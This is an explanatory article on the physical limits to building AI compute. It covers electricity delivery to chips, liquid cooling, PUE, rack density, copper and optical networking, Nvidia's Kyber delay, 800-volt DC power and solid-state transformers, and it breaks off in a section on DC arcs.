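# Rack power, liquid cooling and grid connection as limits on how fast AI compute can be built

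## How does electricity reach an AI chip, and how does the heat leave?

An AI data center is a building or campus full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. The computers stand in racks, metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. Accelerators, which are specialised AI chips such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), do most of the work. A company that wants more AI computing has to buy the chips, supply them with electricity and remove their heat. By the last quarter of 2025, the world's AI data centers had a combined power capacity of about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State, according to *AI energy use*, a collection of analyses by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Analysts disagree over whether powering and cooling the next tens of gigawatts will limit how fast AI computing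 can grow or only make it more expensive. Both views depend on the equipment that carries electricity from the power line to the chip and heat from the chip to the open air.

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in watts. A kilowatt (kW) is a thousand watts, a megawatt (MW) is a million and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion. Energy is the amount of electricity a machine uses over time, so a machine that draws one kilowatt for one hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh). *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives about 29 kWh a day for an average American household, which is an average power of about 1.2 kW. A site needs wires, transformers and a grid connection large enough for the power it draws, and most of its electricity bill depends on how much energy it uses.

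| Scale | Power at full load | Energy in a day | Everyday comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 1 kW | 24 kWh | A microwave oven that never switches off |
| One rack of 72 accelerators | 130 kW | 3,100 kWh | About 100 American homes |
| A hall of 100 such racks | 13 MW | 312,000 kWh | A town of about 11,000 homes |
| A large campus | 1 GW | 24 million kWh | The city of Seattle |

*Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), an International Energy Agency (IEA) report, gives the chip and rack figures, which are for Nvidia's Blackwell generation of GPUs. The hall is an example, since halls vary in size. Seattle uses about nine million megawatt-hours a year, or 1 GW on average, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

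Comparisons between racks and homes depend on whether they use a home's average or peak power draw. Epoch AI uses the average and equates a rack of just over 100 kW with 100 homes. Spencer and Singh compare peak with peak and equate an upcoming 600 kW rack with about 65 households, because a home running many appliances at once can draw around 9 kW.

### From the power line to the chip

Electricity reaches an AI chip through a series of steps that lower the voltage to about one volt, the level at which the chip works. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so each step down in voltage raises the current needed to carry the same power. The heat a wire gives off grows with the square of the current, which is why utilities send power over long distances at high voltage.

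Transmission lines carry power at 100,000 volts or more to a substation, a yard of transformers and switches at or near the site. A transformer there lowers the voltage. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power swings in AI training, utilities typically supply hyperscale data centers (the very large sites that cloud companies run) at 13,800 volts. The power then passes through switchgear, the cabinets of switches and circuit breakers that divide the supply among buildings and isolate faults. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026), a review from the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes the rest of the conventional route. Another transformer lowers the supply to 480 volts of alternating current in the United States, or 400 volts in Europe and Asia.

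The supply then passes through the backup equipment. An uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, holds batteries that run the computers from the instant the main supply fails until diesel generators start. Epoch AI found plans for 238 generators at one site of Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic. Builders have often sized the generators to power the whole site at peak demand, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size of data centers notes that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than that.

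From the UPS, power runs through the hall along a busway, a rail of enclosed conductors, to each rack. Power supplies in the rack convert it to 48 volts of direct current and feed it into a busbar, a solid metal conductor from which every tray of computers draws. Each tray converts the power twice more. The second conversion happens in a voltage regulator beside the chip, which delivers roughly one volt.

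Delivering one kilowatt takes about 2 amperes at 480 volts, 21 amperes at 48 volts and 1,000 amperes at one volt. Designers want to carry 1,000 amperes as short a distance as possible, so the regulator has to sit very close to the chip. Even there, the losses are large enough that engineers treat reducing them as a main design aim, according to *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026), which reviews ways to power a GPU from directly beneath instead of from the side.

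Every conversion turns some power into heat. A conventional UPS converts alternating current to direct current for its batteries and then back again. Lee and colleagues report that placing the batteries in the racks, on the 48-volt side, could save about 10% of the energy used in power delivery.

### From the chip to the open air

Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. A rack that draws 130 kW therefore gives off about 130 kW of heat, which the building has to remove as fast as the chips produce it.

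In an ordinary data center, fans pull cool air through the servers and air conditioners chill the warm air that comes out. Dense AI racks use direct-to-chip cooling, in which a liquid coolant flows through metal plates fixed to the chips and carries their heat out of the rack. The coolant then passes through a coolant distribution unit (CDU), which consists of pumps and a heat exchanger. The heat exchanger transfers the heat to a separate loop of water that serves the whole building, without letting the two liquids mix.

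The building's water then has to release its heat outdoors. Epoch AI describes two common ways to do this, both using a chiller, which moves heat the way a refrigerator does. A water-cooled chiller passes the heat to an outer loop of water that runs to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and cools the rest. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air across hot coils. It evaporates no water, but air carries heat away less efficiently, so this method tends to use more electricity at peak.

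A site must remove as much heat as the power it draws, so its outdoor cooling equipment can be used to estimate its size. Epoch AI measures fans and cooling towers in satellite images and uses them to estimate the power of the computers inside. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, it estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates were nearly exact in both. Converting cooling capacity to computing power adds uncertainty, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Many of the published figures for individual AI sites have this margin of error.

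### What the whole site draws

Data center engineers separate IT power, which the computing equipment draws, from facility power, which the whole site draws, including cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the ratio between them:

PUE = facility power ÷ IT power

A PUE of 1.4 means each watt used by computing equipment requires another 0.4 watts for support. The ratio measures only this overhead, so a site with inefficient chips can still have a low PUE.

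In December 2025 Luke Emberson and Ben Cottier of Epoch AI broke down the power of a typical frontier AI data center at peak, largely from Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 systems. They multiplied GPU power by 1.53 to cover the rest of the server, by 1.14 for other computing equipment, and by a PUE of 1.4. Applied to an imaginary site with 100,000 GPUs of 1 kW each, their factors give the following:

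| Part of the site | Power added | Running total | Share of facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 100 MW | 100 MW | 41% |
| Rest of the servers: ordinary processors, links between chips, storage | 53 MW | 153 MW | 22% |
| Other IT equipment: network switches, management computers | 21 MW | 174 MW | 9% |
| Cooling, electrical losses, lighting | 70 MW | 244 MW | 29% |

A buyer of 100 MW of GPUs thus needs about 244 MW from the grid, and the GPUs use about 40% of the site's power. The least certain factor is the PUE. Emberson and Cottier wanted the ratio at full load, since a grid connection has to cover the peak. They averaged two published values, 1.44 and 1.35, but the 1.44 is a yearly average from a survey. Epoch AI's current method assumes 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon. At that value, the hypothetical site would need 209 MW, and the GPUs would use 48% of it.

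Other published values vary even more widely, mainly because they are averages of different things. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found a mean annual PUE of 1.52 among the operators who answered. Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centers, got 1.36 when it gave larger facilities more weight (*The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers*, 2026). *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, used a model of cooling systems to estimate a PUE of 1.145 in 2024 for US facilities that serve AI equipment. Yearly averages like these are suitable for calculating energy use, but they understate the power a site draws on the hottest afternoon of the year, when its chillers work hardest.

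Developers usually request even more capacity from the utility, to leave a margin for design and redundancy, so a gigawatt in a connection request does not mean a gigawatt of running computers. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that US data centers use only about half of their connection capacity on average, but warn that the figure is poorly documented.

### Cloud work, training and inference

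Most existing data centers were built for cloud computing and company software, such as web pages, searches, payments and databases. These jobs are small and largely independent, so one server may be busy while another idles, and across thousands of servers the peaks and lulls partly cancel out. Operators can therefore install more servers than the building could power if all of them peaked together.

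Training an AI model is a single job spread over thousands of accelerators. At each step, every accelerator computes its share and exchanges results with the others. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the effects on power systems, describes training runs that hold thousands of accelerators at or near their rated power for several days to several months. Because the chips compute and pause at the same time, their power draw rises and falls together. Spencer and Singh cite swings of tens of megawatts, around half of a site's rated capacity, in less than a second.

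Inference is the use of a trained model to answer requests. Its load follows user demand, with daily and weekly peaks, like that of cloud computing. But inference often runs on the same dense racks as training, and operators cannot easily delay requests from waiting users until the grid has spare power.

Measurements from cloud data centers show that training leaves almost no spare power for additional servers. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study in which training peaks came within about 3% of the power limit, while inference left about 21% unused. The same study found that operators could run about 30% more inference servers on a given power supply with little slowing.

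The difference is larger when averaged over a year. Smith and colleagues assume that training servers run at 80% of their computing capacity and that inference servers will reach about 20% by 2030, with idle machines drawing a fifth of their rated power. If full load means rated power, a training server averages 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2), or 84% of its rating, and an inference server 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.2), or 36%. The imaginary 244 MW site would therefore average roughly 205 MW for training and 88 MW for inference, but its wiring and cooling would have to handle 244 MW in both cases. The 20% assumption for inference is weakly supported, since they halved it from 40% in their previous report after talking to industry experts and found no measurements that could confirm it.

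### What a cloud-era building was not built for

AI racks are still rare across data centers as a whole. In the Uptime Institute survey from April and May 2026, the most common rack power density was 4 to 5 kW, and 76% of operators had no rack at 30 kW or above. A 130 kW rack strains the wiring, cooling, floor and network of a building designed for 4 to 5 kW racks.

A 5 kW rack at 48 volts needs a current of about 100 amperes, and a 130 kW rack needs about 2,700. The busbar must be thick and heavy to carry that much current, which is one reason the industry is moving to 800 volts. All of that power turns to heat above less than a square metre of floor, which is more heat than room air can practically remove. The metal, the coolant and the larger number of chips also make the rack heavier. A single AI rack can weigh more than a pick-up truck, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus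 continues to evolve rapidly*.

Training a model strains the network in a way that has no close parallel in cloud work. Independent jobs can run on servers with modest connections between them, but accelerators training a model together have to wait for one another's results, so a slow link leaves expensive chips idle. Builders therefore connect groups of accelerators with very fast links, called a scale-up network, so that each group works almost as one machine. A slower scale-out network then connects the racks into a cluster. Because the fastest links work best over short distances, builders put more chips in the same rack, which concentrates their power use and heat there.

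## Why are AI chips packed so tightly into racks?

Designers accept high rack power density largely so that short copper wires, the cheapest fast links, can connect all the chips in a rack. Nvidia's current racks hold 72 GPUs for this reason. Accelerators would be easier to power and cool if builders spread them out. A rack holding one server with eight GPUs draws about 10 kW, which ordinary fans can handle.

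### One computation on many chips

A large model does not fit on one chip. A model with ten trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), stored at one byte each, would take up 10,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which began shipping in 2026, has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* (2026). Storing the parameters alone would take 35 of these GPUs.

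Engineers divide the work in several ways, and some need much faster links than others. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of the training text and exchanges results with the other groups once per training step. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each large multiplication and must combine their partial results before the next multiplication can start. A model has many layers of these multiplications, so the chips may exchange data hundreds of times in a single pass.

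Mixture-of-experts models add another kind of traffic. Each layer contains many separate sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any given token (a word or part of a word). The chips send each token's data to whichever chips hold the chosen experts, then send the results back (Patel, Xie, Nishball and colleagues, 2026, *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands*). Any chip may therefore need to send data to any other twice per layer.

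Delays between chips matter most when a model is answering a user, because it writes its reply one token at a time. If the model has 100 layers and the chips exchange data twice in each, every token needs 200 exchanges, one after another. These add 1 millisecond per token if each exchange takes 5 microseconds, and 10 milliseconds if each takes 50. With a 10-millisecond delay, the model cannot write more than 100 tokens a second for that user, however fast its chips compute.

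### Scale-up, scale-out and cloud networks

In Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, the scale-up network gives each GPU 3.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth, according to Hardwareluxx's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* (2026). That figure counts both directions. Network engineers usually count bits in one direction, which gives 14.4 terabits per second (Tb/s).

The scale-out network is much slower than the links inside a rack. In October 2026 Nvidia and Oracle announced a server with eight Rubin GPUs and 6.4 Tb/s of scale-out capacity, or 0.8 Tb/s per GPU. A Rubin GPU in an NVL72 can send data to the others in its rack 18 times as fast.

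Cloud networks are slower still, and their designers usually oversubscribe them, which means the links out of a rack can carry only part of what its servers could send together. For example, 48 servers that can each send 25 gigabits per second (Gb/s) can send 1,200 Gb/s in total, but if their rack has four 100 Gb/s links to the rest of the building, only 400 Gb/s can leave it, an oversubscription of three to one. Users of web servers and databases seldom notice, because those servers rarely all send at once. Chips training a model do, which would leave each server with about 8 Gb/s.

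| Network | Speed per GPU or server, one way | Time to send one gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-up, Vera Rubin NVL72 | 14,400 Gb/s | 0.6 milliseconds |
| Scale-out, eight-GPU Rubin server | 800 Gb/s | 10 milliseconds |
| Example cloud rack, all servers sending | 8 Gb/s | 1 second |

### Why copper needs short distances

A copper cable carries a chip's electrical signal directly, while an optical link needs a laser and a converter to turn the signal into light and another converter to turn it back. Copper is cheaper, uses less power and has fewer parts that can fail. But wires weaken high-frequency signals, and faster data requires higher frequencies. At 200 Gb/s per pair of wires, the speed of Nvidia's newest scale-up links, a plain copper cable works over only a metre or two.

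Nvidia's Blackwell racks contain about 5,000 scale-up cables with a total length of around two miles, an average of less than 70 centimetres each. Distance has become a problem even inside a rack. Patel and colleagues explain that in prototypes of Kyber, Nvidia's planned next rack, the tracks printed on a circuit board could not carry the signal from the switch chips to the connectors, so Nvidia ran copper cables above the board instead. Slower signals travel further, and Patel and colleagues also describe a rack of Groq-designed chips whose 100 Gb/s links can join four racks over copper cables with signal-boosting electronics in the plugs.

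Nvidia made the same choice for a rack that contains no accelerators. It holds 256 Vera processors, Nvidia's general-purpose CPUs, packed so closely that they need liquid cooling. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia did this so that copper could reach everything in the rack, and it saves more on optical parts than it spends on the extra cooling. They describe the company's approach as "copper where they can, and optics where they must". Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells research on AI hardware to cloud companies and investors.

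### How many links and switches a cluster needs

A network is non-blocking if all its chips can send at full speed at the same time without overloading any link. One layer of switches is enough inside a rack. Patel and colleagues work through the numbers for Kyber, which has 144 GPUs. Each GPU sends 14.4 Tb/s over 72 pairs of wires, and each switch chip handles 28.8 Tb/s over 144 pairs:

144 GPUs × 14.4 Tb/s ÷ 28.8 Tb/s per switch = 72 switches

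Every GPU has one pair of wires to every switch, so data can reach any other GPU through a single switch. The rack needs 144 × 72, or 10,368, pairs of wires. This layout cannot grow because each switch already uses all 144 of its connections. A version with 288 GPUs would need up to 20,736 additional pairs, along with either switches that have more connections or a less direct network.

Larger clusters need several layers of switches. Suppose each switch has 128 ports of 800 Gb/s. A switch in the bottom layer connects 64 GPUs and uses its other 64 ports to reach the layer above. As long as each layer has as much capacity going up as coming down, the network is non-blocking. The limits for this example are:

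| Layers of switches | Most GPUs | Switches | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 128 | 1 | 128 |
| Two | 8,192 | 192 | 16,384 |
| Three | 524,288 | 20,480 | 1,572,864 |

Connecting a cluster of 100,000 GPUs takes three layers of network switches, with about 3,900 switches and 300,000 links in total. Giving every GPU its full scale-up speed across the whole cluster would take 18 such networks in parallel, or 5.4 million links, most of them too long for copper. Builders avoid this by keeping the heaviest traffic inside the rack.

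### What optical links cost

At Nvidia's 2025 conference, co-founder Jensen Huang said that a plug-in optical transceiver (the module that converts between electricity and light) uses about 30 watts. These modules carry 1.6 Tb/s, twice the link speed in the example. Huang counted six per GPU in a very large cluster, which matches three links with a transceiver at each end. At that rate, transceivers would use 180 watts per GPU, or 18 MW for 100,000 GPUs. Huang gave these figures while introducing a competing technology, and 18 MW is probably on the high side, since Epoch AI's power breakdown includes only 21 MW for all the switches and management computers at a site of that size.

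Optical scale-up links would use even more power, because they carry so much more data. In 2024 Huang said that optical links inside a GB200 NVL72, the first of the 72-GPU racks, would have used 20 kW, a sixth of the rack's 120 kW. The later figure of 30 watts gives nearly the same answer. Each GPU in that rack sends 7.2 Tb/s, enough to fill 4.5 transceivers, and each link needs one at both ends:

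4.5 × 2 × 72 GPUs × 30 watts = 19.4 kW

Rubin GPUs send twice as much data, so the same transceivers would use about 39 kW per rack. The transceivers are also expensive. SemiAnalysis drew up a 576-GPU system with a second layer of plug-in optical links, but Patel and colleagues report that the cost of the optics made it uneconomic.

Optical links also add parts that wear out or get dirty. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Switches and cables caused 35 of them, about one every day and a half, and faulty GPUs and their memory caused far more. If network faults grew in proportion to the number of GPUs, a cluster of 100,000 would have about four a day. Meta counted copper and optical links together, so we cannot tell from these figures how much more often optical links fail.

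Manufacturers are trying to reduce these costs in two ways. One is to improve the plug-in module. In October 2026 Nvidia and Cisco announced a design that would carry four times as much data in the same space and move about 1.3 times as much data per watt. A full module would therefore draw roughly three times as much power as today's, but each switch could connect to more equipment. The companies want to avoid extra layers of switches, which add delay, power use and cost.

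The other is co-packaged optics, which places the converter beside the switch chip, so the electrical signal travels a few millimetres instead of crossing a circuit board to a socket at the front of the switch. Nvidia claimed in 2025 that its version cuts power use by a factor of 3.5 compared with plug-in transceivers. At that ratio, optical scale-up links for a Rubin rack would use about 11 kW instead of 39 kW.

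Cheaper optical links would let a scale-up group extend over several racks, with fewer chips in each. That would ease the load on wiring, cooling and floors, though the site as a whole would need slightly more power, for the lasers. Nvidia instead plans to use optical links to enlarge the group while keeping the racks just as dense. Patel and colleagues describe a system called NVL576 that joins eight full racks by optical links and keeps copper inside each one. In March 2026 they expected only test quantities of it, with larger volumes in Feynman, the generation after Rubin. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site relaying another outlet, reported in June that SemiAnalysis expected mass production of co-packaged optics in 2028 to 2029.

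### Google's and Amazon's racks

Google already spreads its scale-up network over many racks. Ironwood, the TPU it announced in 2025, sits in racks of 64 chips, with copper links inside each rack and optical links between racks. Up to 9,216 chips can work as one group. Google says a full group draws nearly 10 MW, which is about 70 kW for each of the 144 racks. That is roughly half the draw of a Blackwell rack.

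Google limits the number of links by connecting each chip to only six neighbours, so data for a distant chip has to pass through many others. This layout works well when chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, but less well for mixture-of-experts models, in which any chip may need to send data to any other.

Amazon's Trainium2 system joins 64 chips across two racks, which Amazon could cool with air. Its successor, Trainium3, joins up to 144 chips through switches, which is closer to Nvidia's approach. Amazon designs its chips, racks and data centers together, so it can choose a lower density and adapt the network to it. A company that buys Nvidia's racks has to accept the density Nvidia chose.

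### Rack power by generation

Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, kept its scale-up network inside a server of eight GPUs. One such server can draw 10 kW or more (Kleyman, 2026, *The Data Center Density Dilemma*), so a rack of four draws about 40 kW. An operator with weaker cooling could put one or two servers in each rack and keep the same scale-up speed. The NVL72 racks removed that option by extending the scale-up network to the whole rack.

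| Rack | GPUs | Rack power | Power per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, four servers | 32 | About 40 kW | 1.3 kW |
| Blackwell, GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | 72 | About 120 to 135 kW | 1.7 to 1.9 kW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | At most 250 kW | At most 3.5 kW |
| Kyber, as announced in 2025 | 144 | 600 kW | 4.2 kW |

Between Hopper and Blackwell, power per rack rose by a factor of about 3.3. The number of GPUs per rack rose by a factor of 2.25, and the power per GPU, including its share of everything else in the rack, by about 1.4, so tighter packing accounts for most of the increase. A Vera Rubin rack has the same 72 GPUs as a Blackwell rack, so any increase there comes from equipment that uses more power.

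The Vera Rubin figure is an upper limit. IT-Online's *Nvidia opens Vera Rubin architecture to help scale AI factories* (2026) reports that Nvidia has announced MGX 1.2, an open standard that supports racks of up to 250 kW. Manufacturers usually leave a margin in such standards, so a Vera Rubin rack may draw well below 250 kW.

Few data centers have racks like these. Kleyman reports an average of 27 kW per rack in the 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, up from 16 kW a year earlier and 6.1 kW in the first edition, about ten years ago. That average is hard to reconcile with Uptime Institute's survey from the same year, in which racks of 4 to 5 kW were the most common. Very dense racks could account for the difference only if they were fairly common. If every rack drew either 5 kW or 130 kW, more than one in six would have to draw 130 kW for the average to reach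 27 kW.

The two surveys probably reached different operators. Three-quarters of AFCOM's respondents plan to install equipment for AI, and Kleyman's article ends with an invitation to a conference on AI-ready design. AFCOM's figures show a rapid rise among its respondents, but 27 kW is a poor guide to what a typical existing building can hold.

### Kyber and its reported delay

Huang announced Kyber in March 2025 as a 600 kW rack for the second half of 2027. According to Data Center Dynamics, he showed it so early because land, power and engineering for a data center take two to three years to plan. Kyber's servers stand upright, which Nvidia compared to books on a shelf in an October 2025 post. They plug into the front of a large circuit board called a midplane, and the switches plug into the back. The midplane replaces the two miles of cable in earlier racks.

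The board is very difficult to make. The 2025 prototype had four of these boards, and Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who writes about supercomputers, counted more than 10,000 pins on each side of one. The final design had 156 layers of material and wiring, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX develops its own 'Kessel' rack-scale system featuring 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs* (2026), while a modern high-end server motherboard has 15 to 20. A defect in an inner layer can make the whole board useless.

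Nvidia showed a revised Kyber in March 2026 with half as many servers but the same 144 GPUs, because each server now holds four instead of two. Nvidia did not repeat the power figure, and Lockwood wondered whether Kyber had become a 300 kW rack, though a power cabinet on display at the same event could still supply 600 kW. The change of name from NVL576 to NVL144 is misleading, because Nvidia first counted the four pieces of silicon in each GPU package and later counted the packages.

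In early July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had slipped by more than a year, to 2028, because the midplane was so hard to manufacture. SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had cancelled the version of the Rubin Ultra GPU with four pieces of silicon and kept one with two, which has roughly half the performance, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* (2026). If the power fell in proportion, 144 of the smaller GPUs would bring the rack close to Lockwood's 300 kW. Nvidia had also dropped a substitute made of two existing racks back to back. Cloud companies had objected to what SemiAnalysis called its "odd design and heavy operational burden", as quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028* (2026).

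Nvidia responded to the reported delay by telling Tom's Hardware, "Our roadmap is intact" (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, called this a denial and cited Taiwanese suppliers who expected little effect. But the statement gives no date for Kyber, and in August Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia had still not said whether the delay was real. The suppliers also had reason to play down the delay, since shares in several Asian circuit-board makers had just fallen by 10% or more.

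Later reports fit the account of a troubled design. Ohara (2026), in *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra開発中止の真相*, noted that Rubin Ultra was missing from the product plan Nvidia showed in June and, citing several unnamed sources, wrote that two rounds of prototypes had failed because the base that joins the pieces of silicon warped. In November SemiAnalysis reported that SpaceX was developing its own 72-GPU Rubin rack around a simpler midplane with 84 layers, so at least one large customer still thinks the idea is workable. Nvidia also unveiled Kyber Galaxy ahead of its December conference, but that is a smaller Vera Rubin NVL72 for use in orbit, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts space supercomputer amid scrutiny of Jensen Huang* (2026).

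SemiAnalysis's account is more detailed than Nvidia's and fits the other reports, so 2028 is the more likely date. The delay limits how many GPUs can work as one machine, but it has had no visible effect on Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's data center revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October, more than double that of a year earlier, and Nvidia (2026) described Vera Rubin NVL72 as its fastest product launch ever. The Decoder reports that Nvidia plans to make up for the Kyber delay by selling more racks in the existing format. Some buildings planned for 600 kW racks in 2027 may therefore open with racks of 250 kW or less.

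## Why is the voltage inside data centers being raised to 800 volts?

A 600 kW rack would need about 12,000 amperes from a 50-volt busbar, five times as much as a 120 kW Blackwell rack needs. Nvidia and its suppliers plan to feed such racks with 800 volts of direct current (DC), which would cut the current to 750 amperes. The higher voltage saves copper and space in the rack, and some versions remove conversions between the power line and the chip. But direct current is harder to switch off safely during a fault.

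### Current, heat and copper

The current in a conductor equals the power divided by the voltage, I = P/V. The heat it gives off equals the square of the current times the resistance, I²R. Suppose a rack's busbar and its joints have a combined resistance of 50 millionths of an ohm:

| Rack power | Voltage | Current | Heat in the busbar and joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kW | 50 V | 2,400 A | 288 W |
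| 120 kW | 800 V | 150 A | 1.1 W |
| 600 kW | 50 V | 12,000 A | 7,200 W |
| 600 kW | 800 V | 750 A | 28 W |

Raising the voltage 16-fold cuts the current 16-fold and the heat in the same conductor 256-fold (16²). In the worst case, 7.2 kW is lost as heat, which is only 1.2% of what a 600 kW rack draws but more than a whole ordinary rack gives off. This heat builds up in the copper and at the joints.

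Designers can reduce the heat with thicker copper, but that takes up space and adds weight. Nvidia estimated that a 1 MW rack at 54 volts needs up to 200 kg of copper busbar. At 800 volts, about 14 kg would carry the same power with the same current per square millimetre. Nvidia also said the rack busbars in a 1 GW site could need up to half a million tons of copper, but this is a mistake, because a thousand 1 MW racks at 200 kg each would need 200 tonnes.

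The savings are much smaller between the electrical room and the rack, where the voltage is already high. Large buildings use three-phase alternating current (AC), in which three wires share the load. At 480 volts AC, a 120 kW rack draws 144 amperes through each wire, slightly less than the 150 amperes it would draw at 800 volts of direct current (DC). DC therefore saves copper here only because it needs fewer wires.

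In 2025 Nvidia said that an 800-volt DC busway could carry 85% more power than 415-volt AC through conductors of the same size, with 45% less copper. Counting five wires for AC (three live wires, a neutral and an earth) and three for DC gives almost exactly these figures. The same method gives only 28% more power and 22% less copper when the comparison is with a 480-volt AC supply without a neutral, which Nvidia's newest equipment can use.

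### Conversions and efficiency

On the conventional route, power goes through four conversions before it reaches the rack's busbar (one in the transformer, two in the UPS and one in the rack's power supplies), then two more on each tray.

An 800-volt system changes the equipment before the busbar. One version keeps the 480-volt supply and converts it to 800 volts DC beside the rack. Another uses a solid-state transformer to convert the medium-voltage supply (typically 10,000 to 35,000 volts) directly to 800 volts DC. Both versions can replace the UPS with batteries on the DC side. Today's computers still need about 50 volts, so both also need another converter inside the rack.

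| Conversion | Today's AC chain | 800 V from a power rack | 800 V from a solid-state transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium voltage to 480 V AC | 99% | 99% | None |
| UPS, to DC and back | 96% | None | None |
| To 800 V DC | None | 98% | 98% |
| To about 50 V DC | 96% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| **Power that reaches the busbar** | **91.2%** | **95.6%** | **96.5%** |

The transformer and UPS efficiencies are assumptions. The 96% for rack power supplies comes from *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), which allows for a 4% loss in Meta's GB200 racks. The 800-volt figures are the best that suppliers advertise, so real systems will probably be slightly less efficient.

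The gain of about five percentage points matches Nvidia's claim of up to 5%, which *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* repeats. But most of the gain comes from removing the UPS. An operator who kept the UPS and added a power rack would reach 91.7% efficiency, hardly more than today. An operator who kept the AC supply but moved the batteries into the racks would reach about 95%.

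Some suppliers claim far larger efficiency gains. pv magazine's *High-voltage DC design targets AI data center costs* (2026) cites a white paper from Enteligent, a maker of DC converters, which puts the efficiency of conventional systems as low as 78% and that of its own at 94 to 95%. Enteligent's figure for its own system is plausible, but 78% is unusually low for an AC system.

Later racks may carry 800 volts all the way to the computer trays and convert it directly to 12.5 volts. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* reports that this would raise efficiency by about 1% and shrink the converters by about 26%, which helps because board space in the trays is scarce.

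### Power racks, or sidecars

A power rack, often called a sidecar, is a cabinet of power supplies that stands beside the computers and feeds them 800 volts through cables. Nvidia's first model delivers about 660 kW to one or two compute racks, according to the company's 2026 white paper *800 VDC Architecture*, by Huntington and Tu. The sidecar takes 480-volt AC from the existing building through twelve 100-ampere cables. Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, offers one that delivers up to 800 kW, according to Voice&Data's *Vertiv expands 800 VDC portfolio for high-density AI data centres*.

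The main benefit is more space inside the compute rack. Vertiv says moving power supplies and batteries out of the rack frees 8 to 16 rack units, which are 4.4 cm slots for equipment. A typical rack has 42 to 48. The freed space can hold more chips within reach of the rack's short copper links.

Flex (2026), another supplier, claims that its power rack can raise the power available for computing from about 125 kW to as much as 880 kW per rack. That compares a current rack with one built for a future GPU, so it is weak evidence of what the power rack does for equipment on sale now.

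Sidecars also take up floor space. With one power rack for every two compute racks, a third of the positions in a row hold no computers. Nvidia therefore plans to move power conversion to the end of the row, where a "power center" of up to 2 MW would feed the whole row through an overhead busway. Huntington and Tu expect installations no earlier than the third quarter of 2027.

### Solid-state transformers

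An ordinary transformer has coils of wire around an iron core. The core is large and heavy because the grid's current alternates only 50 or 60 times a second, and a transformer needs more iron at lower frequencies. A solid-state transformer uses semiconductor switches to raise the frequency to thousands of cycles a second, passes the power through a much smaller core and converts the output to DC. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which solid-state transformers had about a third of the weight and volume of the conventional equipment, with significantly lower losses.

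The semiconductors are also the solid-state transformer's weak point, because they would be destroyed by short overloads that an ordinary transformer can survive. It therefore has to detect a fault and stop the current almost at once. Its insulation must withstand lightning surges from the grid and the rapid switching inside the transformer. A data center would depend on it around the clock, and Lee and colleagues conclude that its reliability must improve before it can fully replace conventional transformers.

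Existing products are also poorly matched to large AI sites. Most accept about 15,000 volts, according to Huntington and Tu, while many of the largest sites distribute power at 34,500 volts. The models that Delta Electronics and Hitachi developed for fast-charging electric vehicles handle 350 to 400 kW, but Nvidia's hall design calls for blocks of about 4.8 MW. Vertiv has announced a 5 MW model with an efficiency of up to 98%, but pilots and technical validation are still under way, according to DQ Channels' *Vertiv expands 800 VDC power architecture portfolio for high-density AI data centers*.

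### Faults, arcs and standards

When a circuit breaker opens, current can keep flowing through an arc of hot gas between the contacts. On a 60-hertz AC supply, the current falls to zero 120 times a second, which helps the arc go out. Direct current never falls to zero by itself, so an arc can persist. A loose connector can also sustain an arc without drawing enough extra current to trip a breaker.

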